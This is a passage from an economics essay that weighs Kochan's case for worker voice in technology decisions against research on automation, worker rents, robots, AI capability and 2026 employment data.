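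The two programmes can also conflict. Acemoglu and colleagues would loosen occupational licensing so that nurse practitioners with good AI tools could do some work now reserved for doctors. This could lower prices and give nurses better jobs, but it would weaken the bargaining position of the people the licences protect.

### How high pay can attract automation

The sharpest tension concerns worker rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn in their next best job. Rents may come from union bargaining, licences, social norms, or an employer's decision to pay well so that staff work hard.

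Suppose a machinist earns $27 an hour but would earn, and produce, only $20 an hour elsewhere. A machine can do the job for $24 an hour. The firm buys it and saves $3 an hour, but the economy loses $4 an hour, because it spends $24 on a machine to free a worker who would produce $20 in another job. Without the $7 rent, the amount the machinist earns above the outside wage, the firm would have kept the machinist.

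Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, build a model of the whole economy on this mechanism. In one version, a firm pays to create a job and only then bargains with the worker over the wage. The ratio of the worker's pay to pay in a job without rents is

(1 − κ)(1 − β) / (1 − κ − β)

where β is the worker's bargaining power and κ is the share of labour used up in creating the job. If κ is 0.3, raising β from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the premium from 22.5% to 40%. More machines then become cheaper than the worker. A campaign that wins higher wages and nothing else could therefore cost its members their jobs.

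Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for the effect in US data from 1980 to 2016, dividing workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They estimated the share of each group's tasks that machines had taken over, based on the industries its members worked in, how much routine work they did there, and how far robots, software and specialised machinery had reduced labour's share of each industry's income. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the wage range had lost 15–20% of their tasks. Each additional 10 percentage points of task loss was associated with a fall of about 20% in a group's average wage relative to other groups.

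Acemoglu and Restrepo then separated lost rents from the general fall in demand for a group's labour in two ways. One was to compare workers within each group. The lowest paid presumably earn no rents, so a fall in their wages reflects weaker demand, and any additional fall among the better paid reflects the loss of unusually good jobs. For every 10 points of lost tasks, wages fell by 15.3% at the group's 30th percentile, and the larger falls above that level lowered the average wage by a further 3.7%. The steepest losses came between the 70th and 95th percentiles.

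The other method tracked where people worked. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the rent in each type of job from pay gaps between similar workers, pay lost after layoffs, and how rarely people quit. On every measure, automation had moved the affected groups out of high-rent jobs. The estimates imply that the automated jobs paid rents of 19–45%, with a central figure of 35%. Adjusting for unpleasant working conditions, which can also explain high pay, changed the results only slightly. Industries with higher rents also automated more.

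They calculate that automation explains 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups, and that lost rents account for about a fifth of that. They also estimate that automation's cost savings raised productivity by 3% over the 36 years, but that the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60–90% of the gain. The productivity estimate is less secure than the inequality estimate because they assume that every kind of automation cut costs by 30%, a figure taken from industrial robots.

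Unions were losing members throughout this period, so their decline is an obvious rival explanation for the falling pay of the better-paid workers in each group. It explains the results of the second method less well, because Acemoglu and Restrepo held the rent in each type of job constant, so that measure changes only when people move between jobs. If a union had lost its pay premium in a factory that kept its staff, the measure would not have changed.

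However, they did not measure rents by union membership, so their results suggest that firms automate jobs with high rents but don't show how much of this is due to unions.

### Bargaining over the machine as well as the wage

Kochan has a good reply, and Acemoglu and Restrepo supply part of it in a footnote. Their argument assumes that pay is fixed and the firm then decides alone how many people to employ and what to automate. They exempt "efficient bargaining", in which the firm and its workers settle pay and employment together and reach a deal that could not be changed to make both better off.

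In the machinist's case, such a deal exists. The machine costs $24 an hour and the machinist's alternative pays $20, so both sides gain from keeping the machinist at, say, $23. The job survives, though at lower pay than before. If the machine cost only $18, the machinist would not accept a wage low enough to compete with it. But the firm would save $9 an hour by automating, enough to make up the machinist's $7 loss and keep $2. Bargaining over technology would therefore save some jobs and compensate workers for the loss of others.

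This is a strong argument for the kind of bargaining Kochan wants, but also a reason for caution about one of his models, the Treaty of Detroit. The treaty settled pay but not the number of jobs, and under that arrangement rents give employers a reason to automate.

The reply works only if the employer has to negotiate about technology and its competitors cannot undercut the result. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms close unionised plants and move the work to non-union ones. A union could also win a sensible agreement on machines at one company, which might then lose orders to a competitor. In his brief, Kochan anticipates part of this problem by calling for bargaining across regions and sectors, although that would not bind a foreign competitor or an AI developer.

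The rents research also does not show how stronger unions would affect technology overall. A firm that cannot easily replace its staff might look for machines that make them more productive, and Acemoglu and Restrepo leave for future work how labour institutions affect firms' choice between automation and tools that create new tasks.

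## What the evidence says on the points in dispute

### The same machines under different managers

In the 1980s General Motors spent billions of dollars on automation, including $650 million on one factory, but still did not match the performance of Japanese carmakers. Kochan was among the researchers who blamed the way the company organised work around the machines.

In *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992) tested this idea on 62 car-assembly plants around the world. They measured the hours of work each plant needed to build a comparable car, the number of defects in its cars, and the share of welding, painting and assembly steps done by machines. They also scored each plant on a scale from mass production to "lean" production. A lean plant keeps little spare stock, so problems show up quickly, and it trains teams of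 workers to solve them. Its workers often install and debug new equipment, a job that mass-production plants leave to specialists or the vendor. Lean production resembles Kochan's integrated strategy, although the scale also counts stock levels and bonus pay, which have little to do with worker voice.

MacDuffie and Krafcik divided the plants at the average for automation and the average for lean production:

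| Type of plant | Hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Low automation, mass production | 41 | 104 |
| Low automation, lean production | 35 | 73 |
| High automation, mass production | 30 | 79 |
| High automation, lean production | 22 | 49 |

Among the highly automated plants, the lean ones needed eight fewer hours per car and had far fewer defects, so the level of automation alone did not determine how well a plant performed. MacDuffie and Krafcik also argue that automation improves performance more in a lean plant, but their averages support this only weakly. Highly automated plants needed 11 fewer hours per car than less automated ones under mass production and 13 fewer under lean production, and had about 25 fewer defects under both. Very few plants combined low automation with lean production, which makes the comparison even less reliable.

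Better-run firms may do both things well. The six plants with the best combined record all belonged to Japanese companies, which may also have been better at choosing machines or designing cars that are easy to build. The results held up when MacDuffie and Krafcik allowed for plant size and the age of the car's design, but data from 62 plants at one point in time can't rule out general competence as the explanation.

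*Technological Change at Work* (Litwin 2010), published in the *ILR Review* in 2011, came closer to holding everything but worker involvement constant. In the summer of 2005, Kaiser Permanente switched on the same appointment-booking software in all its clinics around Portland, Oregon. Kaiser had taken 15 to 20 front-line workers out of their normal jobs to learn the software first, train their colleagues and pass suggestions to the project's leaders. Staff in some clinics relied on these "super-users" a good deal, while staff in others said that nobody had asked for their views and that a manager or technician had trained them.

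Litwin followed 16 clinics for 35 months, using about 43,000 patient questionnaires and a survey of 396 staff. Patients became more satisfied with the time it took to book by phone once the software was running. The improvement was more than 50% larger in clinics where staff involvement was one standard deviation above average. Involvement made no measurable difference by itself, which suggests it worked by helping staff use the software.

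However, Litwin surveyed the staff only once, two years after the launch, and people in clinics where the software worked well may have remembered the consultation more favorably. The clinics with more involvement may also have started with lower satisfaction and so had more room to improve. Litwin's estimate for the months before the launch suggests this, but it is too imprecise to confirm it.

Neither study measured employment, and higher productivity can mean fewer jobs. A plant that goes from 30 hours per car to 22 needs 27% less labour for the same output, and must sell 36% more cars to keep everyone's hours. MacDuffie and Krafcik thought a commitment to job security was probably essential to lean production, because workers contribute ideas only if they believe the company will look after them in return. Kaiser made such a commitment. Its Labor Management Partnership acknowledges that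 many employees' old jobs disappeared when a new system arrived, but says everyone who wanted to stay got a comparable or better position. This is the partnership's own account, and it doesn't give the number of jobs at Kaiser afterwards.

Kochan also has ties to both studies. He co-edited the book that included the car-plant study, and his name is on the library records of two MIT theses, MacDuffie's *Beyond mass production* (1991) and Litwin's *Information technology and the employment relationship* (2008). The findings are therefore not independent support for his views, though they may still be correct.

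### Robots in the United States and Germany

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied the effect of industrial robots on jobs in local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, assuming that an industry adopts robots at the same rate everywhere. For example, if carmakers nationally add 100 robots per thousand workers, an area with a tenth of its workforce in car plants has a predicted increase of 10 robots per thousand workers from that industry alone. They based the adoption rates on European countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics, to avoid mistaking an American industry's own troubles for the effect of robots.

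Each additional robot in an area was associated with about six fewer jobs there. The national loss was smaller, at about 3.3 jobs per robot, because the rest of the country gained from cheaper goods and higher profits. The national figure is less certain because it depends on a model of how areas trade with each other.

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied the same approach to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. They found no measurable effect on total employment, even though Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but the service sector added roughly as many, mostly in business services such as IT, cleaning and security.

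People who already worked in manufacturing became more likely to stay at their original plant, usually in a different occupation. Factories adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, who started their careers in services instead. Workers who had to leave their plants lost earnings and did not easily recover.

The contrast between the two countries counts against the view that a robot has a fixed effect on jobs, but it does not prove that German unions and works councils (elected bodies that represent a company's employees) made the difference. The studies cover different years, and Germany exports many cars. Robots in the car industry were behind most of the new service jobs. This suggests that foreign demand, which an American region would not gain by copying Germany's labour laws, helped Germany to automate without losing employment.

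A comparison within Germany avoids some of these problems. Dauth and colleagues divided the districts by their 1993 union membership. One more robot per thousand workers was associated with a 0.75% fall in manufacturing jobs in districts with below-median membership and a 0.26% fall in those above the median. Workers' tendency to stay at their original plant was also twice as strong in the more unionised districts.

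This is the result that best fits Kochan's argument, but it is fragile. Dauth and colleagues calculate uncertainty in two ways, and under the stricter one, neither job-loss figure clearly differs from zero and chance could easily explain the gap between them. They also warn that the districts may differ in ways unrelated to unions.

### Whether worker representation holds automation back

Unions might save jobs by discouraging investment in new machines, or they might speed up automation by winning workers better pay or conditions than they could get elsewhere. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, looked for both effects in a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces. About a quarter had a union, works council or similar body. After adjusting for size, industry, country and other differences, workplaces with such a body were 1.4 percentage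 points more likely to use robots, against an average of about 7%, and 3.8 points more likely to use digital tools for analysing data.

Belloc and colleagues doubt that employers automated to escape high wages or hostile unions. The link between workplace representation and automation was stronger in countries where pay is set centrally and representatives have less influence over it, and a history of strikes did not explain the link. It largely disappeared once they accounted for representatives' influence over training and the organisation of work, and for how the firm shared information. This fits Kochan's view that involving workers makes new technology more useful.

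A survey can't show which came first, so Belloc and colleagues also used an Italian rule that gives workers the right to set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. Firms just above and below that threshold should otherwise be similar. Those above it were 6 percentage points more likely to buy advanced digital tools and also did more training, but there was no clear difference in robots. Hiring, departures and employment growth did not differ either. Some of the technology results changed with the statistical method, and results from firms this small are weak evidence about large employers such as hospital groups or carmakers.

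Belloc and colleagues cite other research with mixed results. Genz and co-authors found that works councils reduced the use of digital technology in German plants, except where many employees did physically demanding work. Presidente found more robots in industries and countries with a history of strikes. The effect of employee representation probably depends on whether the representatives can bargain over training and job design as well as pay.

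Deutsche Telekom's call centres are an example of that wider kind of bargaining applied to AI. Virginia Doellgast, who studies employment relations at Cornell, and Nell Geiser, research director of the Communications Workers of America, describe the agreements there in Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*. Management must consult the works council before buying new technology, and the two sides decide together whether to ban a tool or negotiate over it. They must also discuss a "digi-road map" of planned changes and their effects on employment. German law requires the company to pay for an AI expert the council chooses.

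Call-centre staff could choose whether to use an AI assistant that looked up information during calls. Most used it and helped correct its mistakes. Managers reported better service and fewer repeat calls. In a related study, Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady compared telecommunications companies in Germany and Norway. They found that worker representatives in both countries had protected employees' privacy and discretion, though they used different legal powers.

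This is much closer to Kochan's integrated strategy than the AI agreement at Kaiser, which gives workers weaker guarantees about when they will be involved. But Doellgast and Geiser give no job numbers, and Geiser works for a union with a stake in the argument. Under a 2010 agreement, Deutsche Telekom must use automation to reduce subcontracting first. This makes its own employees more secure, but the subcontractors' employees, who were not represented in the negotiations, may lose their work.

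### When AI can do most of the job

Robots and booking software left plenty of work for people, but more capable AI may not. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson claimed in February 2026 that AI works better as a collaborator than as an automatic substitute, but that may not hold for long.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on its newer and harder tasks, and that the length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

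A model that fails half the time on its longest tasks still needs somebody to catch the failures, which leaves room for the collaborator the economists describe. There is least room in software, where automatic tests can catch many mistakes and the model can try again. Most of METR's tasks are of this kind, so they provide much less evidence about nursing or aircraft repair, where a mistake may be hard to spot and hard to undo.

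Employers deciding whether to automate a task also consider the cost, not only whether AI can do it. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), by Svanberg and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, describes a hypothetical bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and run. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that, across the American economy, it would be worth automating only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks that AI could technically do.

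The argument is sound, but the estimate dates from a time when a firm usually had to pay for a system trained on its own task. A general-purpose model spreads that cost over millions of users. The price of the camera system protects the bakers here, and they have no influence over it. Governments can change the calculation through taxes and subsidies, and unions can change it by negotiating severance pay, but a large enough fall in the price of AI would outweigh modest measures of either kind.

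Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on the robot research, takes this reasoning to its limit in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it can grow without. In his model, machines take over all the bottleneck work as computing power expands, while people may keep some of the supplementary work, perhaps in hospitality.

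In Restrepo's model, people would still earn wages, but the value of the computing power needed to replace them would set their pay. Their share of national income would shrink towards zero because computing power keeps growing while the number of workers does not. Suppose workers now receive $60 of every $100 of income. If their pay stayed the same while all other income grew a hundredfold, they would receive about 1.5% of the total.

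Restrepo's result leaves open who owns the computers and how governments tax the income from them, so people would still have choices, but mostly about distribution. His model describes where an economy would end up in the long run, but doesn't estimate how many years a hospital or a union would have before then.

### Missing office jobs and shrinking call centres

The employment figures for 2026 are worrying, but they do not show how much of the job loss is due to AI. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report lists AI as a possible cause.

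The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT's release, before most employers could have reorganised much work around it. Higher interest rates and a correction after heavy pandemic hiring could account for part of the gap.

According to the report, the gap comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. German factories adjusted to robots in much the same way. This is a problem for Kochan because unions and works councils mainly represent people who already have jobs, and a contract that forbids layoffs doesn't help a graduate if the company never advertises the job.

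Call centres are a more direct test, since chatbots do much the same work as the staff. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who left went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

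Yet the Philippine industry association says that its contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, as The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Companies may be moving work to cheaper countries while also automating it, so some of the jobs lost in rich countries may have gone to the Philippines. The association has an interest in making the industry look healthy, and its total includes back-office work as well as calls.

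None of these figures compares employers that adopted AI with similar employers that did not. A proper test of Kochan's claim would also have to compare call centres that use the same AI with and without an agreement like Deutsche Telekom's. It would have to count subcontractors' staff and people who would otherwise have been hired.
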